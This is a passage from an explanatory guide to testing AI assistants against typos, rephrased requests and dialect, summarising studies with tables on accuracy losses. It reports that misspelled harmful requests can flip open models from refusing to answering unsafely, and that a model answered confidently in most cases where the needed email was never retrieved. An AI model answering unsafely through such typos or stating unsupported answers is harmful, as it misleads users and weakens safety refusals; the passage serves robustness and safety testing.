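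The problem grows when a tester uses a checker on requests it wasn't built for. Agarwal and colleagues graded the same GPT-5.3-chat outputs with BFCL's checker and with their own corrected version. On BFCL's single-turn tasks, BFCL's checker gave a score of 84% and the corrected one gave 87%, but across five datasets the scores were 35% and 86%. The corrected checker ignores list order where it doesn't matter, lets an agent omit default values, and accepts differences in case, punctuation and date format. It also accepts longer strings that a small language model rates as similar enough. This similarity check suits a calendar entry's description but is risky for names and addresses, where two similar strings can belong to different customers.

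Formatting can distort consistency scores in the same way. The "I Don't Know" filter may count 3x^2 and 3\*x^2 as different answers, although they mean the same thing. τ-bench avoids much of this problem by comparing databases, but it also checks for exact strings, so an agent that replies in Spanish to a code-switching customer might write "54,04" instead of "54.04" and fail the task.

Language-model graders are more flexible but still make mistakes. Chen and colleagues examined 44 EnronQA answers that a rewrite had turned from right to wrong even though the system had found the right email. Nine were not real failures, because the answer key was faulty or the grader was too strict. If only 20 answers change from right to wrong, a tester can read them all.

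### Finding the stage that failed

A success rate averaged over all kinds of changes also hides which kinds the assistant handled badly. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) alters tools and their results rather than user messages. The agents it tested succeeded 93% of the time when tools had unfamiliar names but only 14% of the time when part of a tool's result was missing.

Chen and colleagues therefore scored the intermediate steps. For questions about the archive, they recorded whether the right email was in the top five search results. For agents, they counted the required tool calls made, the unrequested calls made, and the tasks in which the agent made no calls. An agent that cancels the wrong meeting and one that does nothing both score 0, but they need different fixes.

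In Yusuf's case, the tester could log the last step the agent completed: identity check, order lookup, choice of keyboard, confirmation or exchange. If conversations with misspellings mostly stop at the identity check, a more tolerant name search might recover most of the loss, but it wouldn't help when the agent finds the order and then picks a keyboard with silent switches.

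## Typing errors

Most of the evidence on how much typos reduce performance comes from small open models answering single questions, and the studies differ on how many typos a model can tolerate.

### How a typo generator works

Suppose a tester wants typos in 20% of the words in Yusuf's request: "I'd like to exchange the mechanical keyboard in order #W2378156 for one with clicky switches." MulTypo, the generator from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, would go through these steps:

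1. Set aside protected words. MulTypo skips numbers, whether in digits or in words, so it leaves "#W2378156" and "one" alone.
2. Work out how many typos to add. The message has 15 words, so 20% is three.
3. Draw a word at random, with a chance proportional to the square root of its length. "Mechanical" is five times as long as "in" but only about 2.2 times as likely to come up. Once a word has a typo, the program halves its weight, which spreads the errors out.
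4. Draw an operation. Replacing, deleting and swapping letters each have a 28.25% chance, and inserting a letter has a 15.25% chance.
5. Draw a position in the word. The program never picks the first letter, which typists rarely get wrong, and it favours letters near the end.
6. Make the edit, check that the word has changed, and repeat until there are three typos.

If the program draws a replacement in "exchange", a swap in "mechanical" and a deletion in "switches", the agent might receive:

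"I'd like to exchsnge the mehcanical keyboard in order #W2378156 for one with clicky swiches."

The typo "exchsnge" replaces the "a" in "exchange" with "s", which is next to it on the keyboard. MulTypo swaps two letters only if different hands type them, as with the "c" and "h" in "exchange", because such slips usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. It would not swap the "e" and "r" in "order", because the left hand types both. A fixed random seed makes the typos repeatable.

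Neighbouring keys vary by language. The key to the right of "t" is "y" on an English keyboard but "z" on a German one. MulTypo has layouts for twelve languages: Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, English, French, Georgian, German, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Russian and Tamil. In a test of realism, people judged 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a generator that ignores the keyboard layout. English raters found an average of 10.0 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. In Arabic there was no significant difference (6.0 and 6.6).

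### What each kind of typo costs

Hu and colleagues give their generator, HIVE, six keyboard operations. Five imitate a slip of the finger, and the sixth, a random letter, is a control. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on six benchmarks. Three test school arithmetic, one tests Python programming, and two use multiple-choice questions. Including the speech changes and controls, the tests produced about 550,000 scored answers.

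The table shows each operation applied to the phrase "clicky switches". The relative loss is an average over all six benchmarks, and the last column gives the drop on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

| Error | Result | Relative loss | Points lost on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letter | clicky swimches | 5.9% | 5.1 |
| Neighbouring key | clicky swutches | 5.0% | 4.2 |
| Two letters swapped | clicky swithces | 2.8% | 1.9 |
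| Extra neighbouring key | clicky switrches | 2.1% | 1.3 |
| Doubled letter | clicky swittches | 1.4% | 0.6 |
| Lost space | clickyswitches | 0.9% | 1.0 |

These losses are modest, about a third of the average loss from changes that imitate speech. They also vary by task, with random letters lowering scores by 4.8 points on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, but by only 1.8 on the science and maths questions of MMLU-Pro. The models answered just a third of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

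### How the loss grows with the dose

Hu and colleagues then raised the share of misspelled words from 6% to 100%. Accuracy barely changed until about 12% of words were misspelled. Beyond that it fell quickly, and when every word was misspelled it was 30 to 40 points lower on GSM8K.

Errors do more harm when they fall in the same word. Making three edits per word in 20% of the words does about twice as much harm as making one edit per word in 50%, although the total number of edits is similar (60 and 50 per 100 words). A reader can recover "switches" from "swutches", but it is almost impossible to recover from "swotvhrs", which has three wrong letters.

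The flat stretch up to 12% may be particular to that test. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K and three tests of reading and common sense. Averaged over models and tasks, accuracy fell steadily as neighbouring-key errors increased:

| Words with an error | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.9% |
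| 5% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 60.9% |
| 20% | 49.1% |
| 30% | 38.5% |

Part of the difference arises because Hu and colleagues protect numbers from errors, while Zhu and colleagues allow errors in them. On GSM8K, swapping characters in 10% of words lowered average accuracy from 68.6% to 44.4%, while neighbouring-key errors lowered it to 55.7%. On the other three tasks, the two kinds of error did similar damage. Some of the measured loss comes from edits that changed the question. A swap can turn 48 into 84, and a model that solves the altered problem correctly is still marked wrong. Of the questions the models had answered correctly in the clean version, they got 77% wrong when a swap affected a number and 33% wrong when it didn't.

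On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense with two options per question, the four models did no better than guessing once 30% of words had a neighbouring-key error. Typos did much less damage in the MulTypo results. A Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scored 76.6% on reading comprehension with typos in 10% of words and 64.9% with typos in 40%. Because the results differ so much, testers should measure their own assistant at several typo rates rather than rely on a "safe" rate from any of these studies.

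### Why some typos do more harm

Hu and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to changes in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads. For each of 18 changes, including the spoken ones, they measured the share of the original question's tokens that were kept and the share of the altered question's tokens that were new. The share kept correlated strongly with the change in accuracy (r = 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), while the share of new tokens correlated only weakly (r = −0.28).

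Adding fillers such as "um" throughout a question keeps 94.7% of its tokens, adds 46% more, and lowers performance by 2.6 points. Compressing a spoken question into a terse one keeps only 52.1% of the tokens and lowers performance by 15.3 points, but compression can also remove information, so the lost tokens may not be the only reason for that drop.

Zhu and colleagues also found that fillers were nearly harmless, while typos that broke words into more pieces were more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one. Their attempt to rule out the effect of length was less convincing. On 500 GSM8K questions, one model scored 69.4% on the clean text and 66.2% on text padded with neutral words. On text made equally long by typos, it scored 64.2% with neighbouring-key errors and 68.2% with swaps. These differences are small, and the swaps did less harm than the padding. Neighbouring-key errors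 lowered the score by about 5 points here, but the same rate of these errors had lowered the same model's score by 18 points in the main test, so it is hard to rely on either figure alone.

Replacing a letter with a neighbouring key lowers scores slightly less than replacing it with a random letter, by 3.07 points against 3.61, and the difference is statistically significant. Both kinds of typo should break about the same number of tokens, so that number alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that a neighbouring key less often creates a plausible but wrong token, because the standard keyboard separates letters that commonly occur together. The random-letter typo "swimches" in the table, for instance, contains "swim". Another possibility is that models have seen many neighbouring-key slips in their training text.

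The MulTypo comparison found a difference in the same direction, but a much larger one. With typos in 40% of words, the Gemma model solved 42.7% of multilingual arithmetic problems when MulTypo generated the typos and 26.0% when the generator that ignores the keyboard did. With real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, it solved 36.2%. Keyboard position made only half a point of difference in HIVE, so it probably can't explain the whole gap of nearly 17 points here.

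The effect of a typo also depends on whether the original letters are still there. When Hu and colleagues changed 15.7% of the characters, replacing letters lowered scores by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered scores by 2.4. A swap usually breaks the word's token too, so the number of surviving tokens doesn't fully explain the difference. The model may be able to recognize a word from its letters even when they are in the wrong order.

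Whether a misspelled word is relevant to the task can matter more than any of the factors above. Zhu and colleagues used arithmetic problems that included an irrelevant sentence, and introduced the same amount of misspelling into either the relevant part or the irrelevant sentence. Typos in the relevant part lowered scores by 21.0 points. Typos in the irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. This difference is not visible in tests that report only the percentage of misspelled words.

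Zhu and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences a language model's processing of the others. Broken words drew an unusually large share of it. For arithmetic problems with swapped letters, the researchers replaced the attention pattern, the tokens' internal values, or both with those from the clean question. Replacing both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four models. Replacing attention alone made three of the four significantly worse, presumably because it directed them to words they still couldn't process correctly.

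### Typos in other languages

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* covers 18 open models from three families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, multiple-choice questions, arithmetic and translation. Typos reduced performance most on arithmetic, where the Qwen models' accuracy fell from about 40% to 27% with typos in 70% of words. Their accuracy on the sentence-pair task hardly changed at a 10% typo rate.

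The table shows the relative loss for a selection of languages with typos in 10% of words.

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0% gain | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| French | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Russian | 11.9% | 4.7% | 15.8% |
| Hindi | 9.4% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 10.6% | 17.5% | 5.9% |

Models generally lost less in languages written in the Latin alphabet, perhaps because they had seen more text in them, including text with typos. Qwen, however, lost less in Russian than in English. OLMo's small loss in Bengali doesn't show robustness, because it scored only 20.3 on clean Bengali text. Small differences between rows are also hard to interpret because the languages weren't all tested on the same tasks.

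Larger models handled typos better in some families. At a 10% typo rate, the smallest Gemma models lost 9.9% of their score on clean text, and the largest lost 3.7%. But in the Qwen family, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7%, and the middle size lost 8.2%.

MulTypo doesn't cover Chinese, which people usually type by spelling out the sound and then choosing a character. To imitate neighbouring-key typos in Chinese, Zhu and colleagues replaced characters with ones that have nearby numbers in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. A 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 94% to 64%. But few people would make these substitutions when typing, and a more realistic test would choose a wrong character with the same sound.

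### Typos in second-language English

People who write English as a second language make typos too. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, tested whether the two kinds of difficulty add up. They rewrote questions in the style of beginners from eight language backgrounds, then used MulTypo to add typos to 10%, 40% or 70% of words. They tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two small open models on six benchmarks, and calculated:

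interaction = (loss from beginner English + loss from typos) − loss from both together

A positive result means that the combination does less harm than the separate effects added together. For example, Llama-3-8B was tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with beginner English in the style of an Arabic speaker and typos in 70% of words. Beginner English alone lowered its score by 21.6 points and typos alone by 19.1, but together they lowered it by 27.1, so the interaction was 13.6 points. Some overlap is inevitable, because a question the model already gets wrong can't lower the score again.

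The combined loss was usually smaller than the sum of the separate losses on MMLU and on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and about equal to it on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues report an average interaction of about 11 points for GPT-5.2 on MMLU, but this doesn't match their accuracy figures. In the Arabic example, beginner English lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 16.9 points, typos by 4.9 and both together by 21.6, almost exactly the sum.

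Part of the 16.9-point loss from beginner English may come from changes in the questions themselves, because rewriting a technical question in beginner's English can easily remove a detail needed to answer it.

Results differed on MT-Bench, which has multi-turn conversations. GPT-4o scored the replies, giving GPT-5.2 an average of 4.40 on clean messages. Beginner English lowered this by 0.47, and typos in 70% of words lowered it by 0.22. Across all typo rates, combining beginner English with typos lowered GPT-5.2's score by 0.21 more than the sum of the separate losses, and DeepSeek's by 0.15 more. Of the small models, Qwen lost less than the sum and Llama about the same. A misread first message might also spoil the second reply, though Liu and colleagues didn't test this. The user's messages in MT-Bench are fixed in advance, so a model gains nothing by asking what the user meant.

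GPT-5.2, the strongest model, had the largest typo loss on IFEval, which checks whether a reply follows precise instructions, such as including a certain keyword. With typos in 70% of words, its score fell from 78.4% to 52.9%, a bigger drop than either small model's. At the same typo rate, its score fell only 0.9 points on AlpacaFarm, where a judge compares the model's free-form answer with a reference answer. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged but can misspell keywords, which may have made some IFEval tasks impossible to pass. A tester can avoid this by keeping typos out of every string the checker looks for.

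### Medical, legal and safety questions

A small change in accuracy matters more when the answer affects someone's health. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages to GPT-4 and three other models. Their program inserted or replaced letters at 3% of character positions. At that rate, a five-letter word has about a 14% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.97⁵), slightly above the error rate at which accuracy began to fall in HIVE.

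Gourabathina and colleagues recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. After subtracting the variation between repeated runs of the unaltered messages, they found that typos changed the advice about self-care in an extra 7.0% of cases, about seeing a clinician in 3.1%, and about resources in 0.9%. Fewer changes were clearly harmful. Models wrongly switched to recommending self-care more often, by 1.8 percentage points. They also wrongly withdrew advice to see a clinician more often, by 1.1 points, but this increase was not statistically significant.

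They also tested diagnosis in multi-turn conversations with a simulated patient, where typos lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. This result is harder to interpret because very different edits had nearly the same effect. In the same setting, replacing full stops with exclamation marks lowered accuracy by 7.6 points and putting everything in lower case lowered it by 7.2, so something else common to all the altered runs may be responsible. The typos also went into the clinician's case description that the simulated patient's answers were based on, so the patient's own messages may not have contained any.

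Comparing models with doctors would show how much variation is reasonable. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for changes of tone and gender, but not for typos. On cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation for both versions, the physicians' average accuracy changed by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6.

The evidence on legal questions is more limited. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put a typo in every second, third or fourth word of legal questions. All three models tested did worse, by different amounts, but the test was too small to establish how much worse.

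The right response to a harmful request is usually a refusal. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, found that typos and rephrasing made open models switch from refusals to unsafe answers and from unsafe answers to refusals. The paired drop can hide these switches because they offset each other, so a safety tester should separately count the requests that a model refuses in their clean form but answers when they are misspelled.

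### How far small-model results carry over

Hu and colleagues warn against using their figures as estimates for a deployed frontier assistant. The tests on larger models support that caution. Liu and colleagues' MMLU results with typos alone were:

| Model | Clean | 10% of words | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 83.9% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6% | 81.6% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
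| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2% | 68.6% | 65.6% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2% | 58.7% | 54.0% | 50.1% |

At the highest level of typing errors, GPT-5.2 lost 4.9 points, about a quarter of Llama's loss. But model size alone is a poor predictor of the loss, because the two small models, Llama and Qwen, differed greatly from each other, and Qwen lost little more than DeepSeek, a far larger model.

Zhu and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for strong models. Neighbouring-key errors in 10% of words lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 9.3 points across their four tasks, compared with 11 to 15 points for the small models. They tested GPT-5.4 on only 100 questions per task, so its result on any one task is uncertain, but a drop of 9.3 points over 400 questions is unlikely to be chance.

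Damaged numbers are the problem most likely to persist as models improve. In the same study, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 1 point on GSM8K to neighbouring-key errors and 13 to swaps, while GPT-5.4 lost 4 and 15 points respectively. A more capable model can recognise more misspelled words, but no model can detect that 84 should have been 48 if the message contains no other clue.

The evidence conflicts on whether reasoning before answering helps models handle typing errors. In HIVE, neighbouring-key errors lowered Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score by 6.8 points without reasoning and by 1.8 with it. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, however, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's average loss from 9.3 points to 14.7.

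Small models are therefore useful for finding which typing errors and tasks deserve attention, such as altered numbers and multi-step arithmetic, but not for predicting how many customers a stronger assistant will fail. Nearly all these tests also use fixed questions, so their figures include mistakes that an agent could avoid by asking the user to clarify.

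## Rephrased requests

People word the same request in different ways, even when they spell everything correctly. A plain paraphrase uses near-synonyms or rearranges the sentence, while a change of style alters how direct, formal, long, emotional or grammatical the message is. Plain paraphrases barely change an assistant's average score, but some changes of style cause agents to leave work unfinished.

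The table shows an invented request to an email assistant. After the paraphrase come the six styles that Chen and colleagues tested.

| Wording | Request |
|---|---|
| Original | Find Dana's email about the keyboard delivery and tell Lee what day it's coming. |
| Paraphrase | Look up Dana's message on the keyboard delivery and let Lee know which day it will arrive. |
| Indirect | Lee still doesn't know what day the keyboard delivery is coming, and it's in Dana's email. |
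| Formal | I wanted to check whether you would be able to find Dana's email about the keyboard delivery and inform Lee of the day it will arrive. |
| Casual | hey can u find dana's email about the keyboard delivery n tell lee what day its coming |
| Long-winded | Sorry, just out of a budget meeting and no coffee yet, anyway can you find Dana's email about the keyboard delivery and tell Lee what day it's coming, my inbox is a disaster. |
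| Emotionally charged | I can't keep digging for this. Dana's email, the keyboard delivery, what day is it coming? Find it and tell Lee, please. |
| Ungrammatical | Dana email about keyboard delivery, you find, and what day it come you tell to Lee. |

### Getting varied rewordings from a model

A tester who asks a language model to rephrase 400 requests indirectly, one at a time, may get hundreds that start with "I was wondering". Chen and colleagues found that a model used this way repeats one stock opening, so the test covers a single phrase rather than a style. This is mode collapse, which *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines as outputs that are more alike than samples from the population they are meant to represent.

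The likely cause is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people who rate answers during that training tend to prefer familiar text, and the model learns to produce it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also traces the problem to this stage. The models it covers can describe a range of possible answers but don't reproduce that range across separate calls.

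The remedy is to ask for several versions in one call, which is called verbalized sampling. Usually, the model lists versions with a probability for each, and a program draws one. Chen and colleagues left out the probabilities and had GPT-5.4-mini write six versions per call, each with a different framing from a menu. The menu for indirect requests has twelve framings, such as stating a wish, mentioning a missing piece of information or saying that someone else asked. A program discarded the versions that failed the checks and, of the rest, kept the one whose opening words it had used least.

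The control versions were made with a single plain rewrite, so some of the difference between them and the styled versions could come from the styled versions' more varied wording.

### What each style costs

The main model was GPT-5.6 Terra. On EnronQA, it answered 400 questions using emails that a search program had found in a user's inbox. ToolTalk has 50 conversations, and the agent succeeds only if it makes every required tool call and takes no wrong action. WorkBench has 90 email tasks, and a program scores each one by the final state of the database. The table gives the clean baseline and the change in points for each wording. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

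| Wording | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indirect | −3.2\* | −22.4\* | −10.7\* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9\* | −12.2\* |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Long-winded | −3.0\* | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Emotionally charged | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5\* |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3\* | −4.1 |
| Indian English | −3.9\* | −14.7\* | −1.9 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | −2.6\* | −8.7\* | −7.0\* |
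| Black South African English | −2.7\* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7\* | −6.8 | −0.4 |

Of the style changes, only indirectness significantly lowers all three scores. ToolTalk has so few conversations that the 95% interval for its loss from indirectness runs from 10.9 to 35.4 points. If Chen and colleagues had applied the Holm correction to all 42 comparisons, only the indirect and formal losses on ToolTalk would clearly have remained significant.

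Results from other models also support the finding on indirect requests. On ToolTalk, indirect requests lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 19.7 points and Kimi-K2.6's by 14.3. Formal requests lowered them by 16.7 and 3.5 points, though the Kimi drop could be chance. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best clean scores of the three but also the largest drops, partly because it started higher. Relative to clean scores, indirect wording reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by about half, GPT-5.6 Terra's by about two-fifths and Kimi's by just over a third.

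Dialect affected some models much more than others. On ToolTalk, Black South African English lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 18.0 points but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Terra's. Dialect didn't significantly lower Kimi's score on either benchmark it ran. The program that wrote these versions applied each variety's grammatical features as densely as it could, so the figures describe a worst case. On EnronQA, the four varieties lowered scores by 3.0 points on average, and ungrammatical wording lowered them by 1.8. Chen and colleagues suggest that isolated grammatical errors therefore don't explain the whole dialect effect, but a gap of about one point is weak evidence.

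### Three ways to fail the same request

To carry out the request about Dana's email, the assistant has to find the email, read the right detail from it and write to Lee. It can fail at any of these steps, and different wordings affect different steps.

Long-winded requests mainly disrupt the search. BM25, a widely used search method, ranks emails by the words they share with the request. The long-winded request in the table also contains "budget", "meeting" and "coffee", so emails about those can push Dana's out of the top five. With BM25, long-winded wording lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy on EnronQA by 26.0 points and the share of questions with the right email in the top five by 28.0 points. When BM25 had found the right email with the original request, it still found it 95.7% of the time if the rewrite was up to about 2.4 times as long, but only 44.6% of the time if the rewrite was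 at least 3.6 times as long.

The table's EnronQA column shows results for SPLADE, a search method that learns how much weight to give each word. With SPLADE, padding hardly changed how often the search found the right email, and accuracy fell by only 3.0 points. The search method also matters for other styles. With BGE-M3, which compares numerical representations of meaning, casual wording lowered accuracy by a significant 3.2 points.

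A failed search often produces a wrong answer instead of a message that the email is missing, so Lee would probably be told the wrong day. Chen and colleagues examined 237 cases in which the right email never reached GPT-5.6 Terra. The model answered confidently in 176 of them and reported the fact absent in only 55.

Indirect requests can fail even after a successful search. The assistant might open Dana's email and reply with the courier's name instead of the day. Changes of style caused 44 such failures. In four of them the assistant gave the wrong kind of answer, and in two it wrongly said that the email didn't contain the information. Neither mistake appeared among the 74 other wrong answers. The most common error, a statement the email didn't support, was about equally common in both groups, so it is not specific to rewording.

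The search may still account for about half of the accuracy lost with indirect phrasing, since the right email reached the top five results 1.75 percentage points less often and accuracy fell by 3.2 points. For the dialects, the drops were 0.9 and 3.0 points, so more of the loss may come from the answering step. Across the six styles, 4.3% of previously correct answers became wrong on questions that needed at least three steps of reasoning, compared with 1.6% on simple questions.

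Formal requests mostly cause agents to omit actions. The assistant might tell the user the delivery day but never write to Lee, which is easy to miss if the reply sounds helpful. On ToolTalk, the share of required calls agents made fell by 11.3 points with indirect wording and 10.3 with formal wording, while the rate of wrong actions didn't change significantly. On WorkBench, formal wording raised the share of tasks with no tool call from 0.4% to 12.2%, which explains nearly the whole loss. Unwanted changes to the database fell from 8.9% to 4.8%.

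When requests were worded indirectly, the agent failed to make any tool call in only 1.5% of WorkBench tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that it acted but left the database in the wrong state. They cite an 8.4-point fall in call F1, which combines the share of required calls the agent made with the share of its calls that were required. Call F1 is a poor guide here, because casual wording lowered it by 14.8 points but barely changed task success. The casual rewrites were entirely in lower case, including names, so the agent may have copied lower-case text into its calls, which would fail the F1 comparison but pass the database check.

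Chen and colleagues suggest that politeness stops an agent from acting because indirect and formal wording hides the instruction. In the table, "tell" is a main verb of the original request, but the indirect version drops it and the formal one puts its equivalent, "inform", in a subordinate clause. Across WorkBench, the original main verb kept its role in 31% of plain direct rewrites, 16% of formal ones and 5% of indirect ones. But it also kept its role in only 14% of long-winded rewrites, which did little harm, so the position of the verb can't be the full explanation.

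The rewriting instructions may also have contributed. They suggest formal openings such as "Could you please confirm...", which suit a question about an email but can turn a command like "delete this" into a request to confirm something. An agent could reasonably reply to that request without deleting anything.

### Is an indirect request the same request?

Someone who writes "Lee still doesn't know what day the keyboard delivery is coming" might want the assistant to tell Lee, or might only be explaining why they need the date. Chen and colleagues rely on a language model to check that the rewritten message still makes the same request. This works well for questions: all 400 indirect rewrites on EnronQA passed, and it is hard to see what else their writers could have wanted.

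The check is less convincing for actions. Only 83% of indirect rewrites passed it on ToolTalk and 73% on WorkBench, and the WorkBench result may include some rewrites that failed it. The published instructions for the check also limit the judge to considering "the information requested", but two messages can concern the same information even if only one requests an action.

An unsure agent could ask, "Shall I email Lee?" But ToolTalk replays recorded conversations, so nobody answers and the missing tool call counts as a failure. The 22.4-point loss may therefore partly reflect sensible caution, not just misunderstanding. A tester could separate the two by letting a simulated user reply. For an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a record, asking first is arguably the better response to a hint.

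### Plain paraphrase

The most careful recent study of paraphrase in assistants without tools is *Same Question, Different Answers* by Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026). They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, and discarded versions that were too close to the original or failed either of two automatic checks that the meaning was unchanged. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest of the 13 models they tested. A question counts as "conflicting" if the answers to its different wordings didn't all receive the same grade.

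| Benchmark | Original wording | Average over all wordings | Conflicting questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

Rephrasing lowers average scores by a few points at most, but it changes many individual results, and those changes largely cancel out. One small Qwen model had exactly the same accuracy on TruthfulQA whether it answered the original questions or took a majority vote over all wordings, but the results differed on 23% of questions. On the two factual benchmarks, a switch between a wrong answer and no answer also counts as a difference, even though neither is correct. In the Qwen family, larger models and models that reasoned before answering were more consistent.

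Some of the loss on arithmetic may come from faulty paraphrases. All eight models that scored above 90% on the original GSM8K questions lost between 4.3 and 6.3 points, and such similar losses could mean that the same few bad rewordings caused errors in every model. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of about 1,250 pairs, so some faulty paraphrases could have passed. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

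*FormInv* (2026) restated mathematical theorems and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was 86% accurate but answered inconsistently on half of them. The paper also shows how easily rephrasing can change a statement's meaning by mistake. Its opening example treats "√x > 0" and "0 ≤ √x" as equivalent, but they differ when x is 0.

Otmakhova and colleagues compared rewording with misspelling in FLUKE, using about 100 altered items for each change and task. These are the flip rates for GPT-5:

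| Change | Working out what a pronoun refers to | School arithmetic | Following precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 7.1% | 1.0% | 6.2% |
| Active to passive | 9.5% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Casual style | 14.0% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| Singlish | 2.9% | 1.0% | 11.0% |

FLUKE concludes that models are generally less robust to natural rewording than to corrupted text. The comparison makes misspelling look less harmful, though, because FLUKE's misspellings typically change one letter, while a change of style can rewrite the whole sentence. The flip rates also include random variation, and at this sample size one item changes the rate by a full percentage point. On arithmetic, the flip rate for casual style fell from 16% to 6% as Llama models grew from 8 to 70 billion parameters, but stayed at 6% with 405 billion.

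Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions that surround a question. On one science benchmark, the standard deviation of a Gemma model's accuracy across the versions was 28 points with the usual automatic scoring and 0.5 with a language model as the judge. This is good evidence about average scores, but individual results were less stable. When people graded a sample of the answers, only 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 versions. The study also varied only the tester's instructions, not the user's question.

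Small models remain sensitive to rephrasing, and the errors can matter more than the drop in accuracy suggests. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026) tested small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models that turn an operator's request into a formal specification. Rephrasing lowered the score on valid requests by up to 9.4 points and the rate at which models rejected invalid requests by up to 18.8, so a test with only valid requests would miss the larger effect.

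There is little direct evidence on how rephrasing affects the accuracy of the newest large models. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent alien creatures and scored how far each creature departed from life on Earth. GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 across six wordings of the prompt, so wording still influences open-ended writing, though each average rests on only ten responses. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of easy questions correctly on one attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeats and close variants. The variants are related tasks, not pure paraphrases, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

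The plain rewrites that Chen and colleagues used as controls are probably the best evidence of how paraphrase affects a recent model. On EnronQA, none of the four kinds changed GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy by more than half a point. On the agent benchmarks, the changes ranged from a loss of 9.0 points to a gain of 4.1. Only the largest loss was significant, and it came from shortening ToolTalk requests that were already brief. Plain paraphrase therefore has little effect on a strong model's average score when it answers questions, though it can still change individual answers. For agents, the tests are too small to rule out a loss of several points. A tester with a limited budget should start with indirect and formal requests, where the losses are larger.

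## Dialect

African American Vernacular English (AAVE), which many Black Americans speak, has its own grammar. "The keyboard be disconnecting" means that it disconnects regularly, while "the keyboard disconnecting" means that it is doing so now. A support agent should respond differently to the two messages. The grammar also lets speakers drop "is" from "the keyboard is broken", but not from the end of "I don't know where it is".

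A test that treats dialect as a kind of typo ignores these rules. A program that deletes verbs at random will produce sentences no speaker would say, and if it deletes "be" from the first message, the message will describe a current fault instead of a recurring one. Anyone can mistype a word occasionally, but some customers write in a dialect in every message, so an assistant that handles the dialect badly will fail the same people repeatedly. Asking them to rephrase may not help.

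### One sentence through a rule-based program

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-VALUE*, wrote a program that turns Standard American English (SAE), the variety most benchmarks use, into 50 other varieties. It has rules for 189 of the 235 grammatical features in eWAVE, an atlas that linguists compiled from published research. The atlas rates how common each feature is in each variety, and the program converts the rating into a probability:

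| Rating in the atlas | Chance of applying the feature |
|---|---|
| Pervasive or obligatory | 100% |
| Neither pervasive nor rare | 60% |
| Rare | 30% |
| Absent, or no information | 0% |

Suppose Yusuf writes "The keyboard in my order was scratched by the courier", and the tester wants a version in Colloquial Singapore English. The transformation might go like this:

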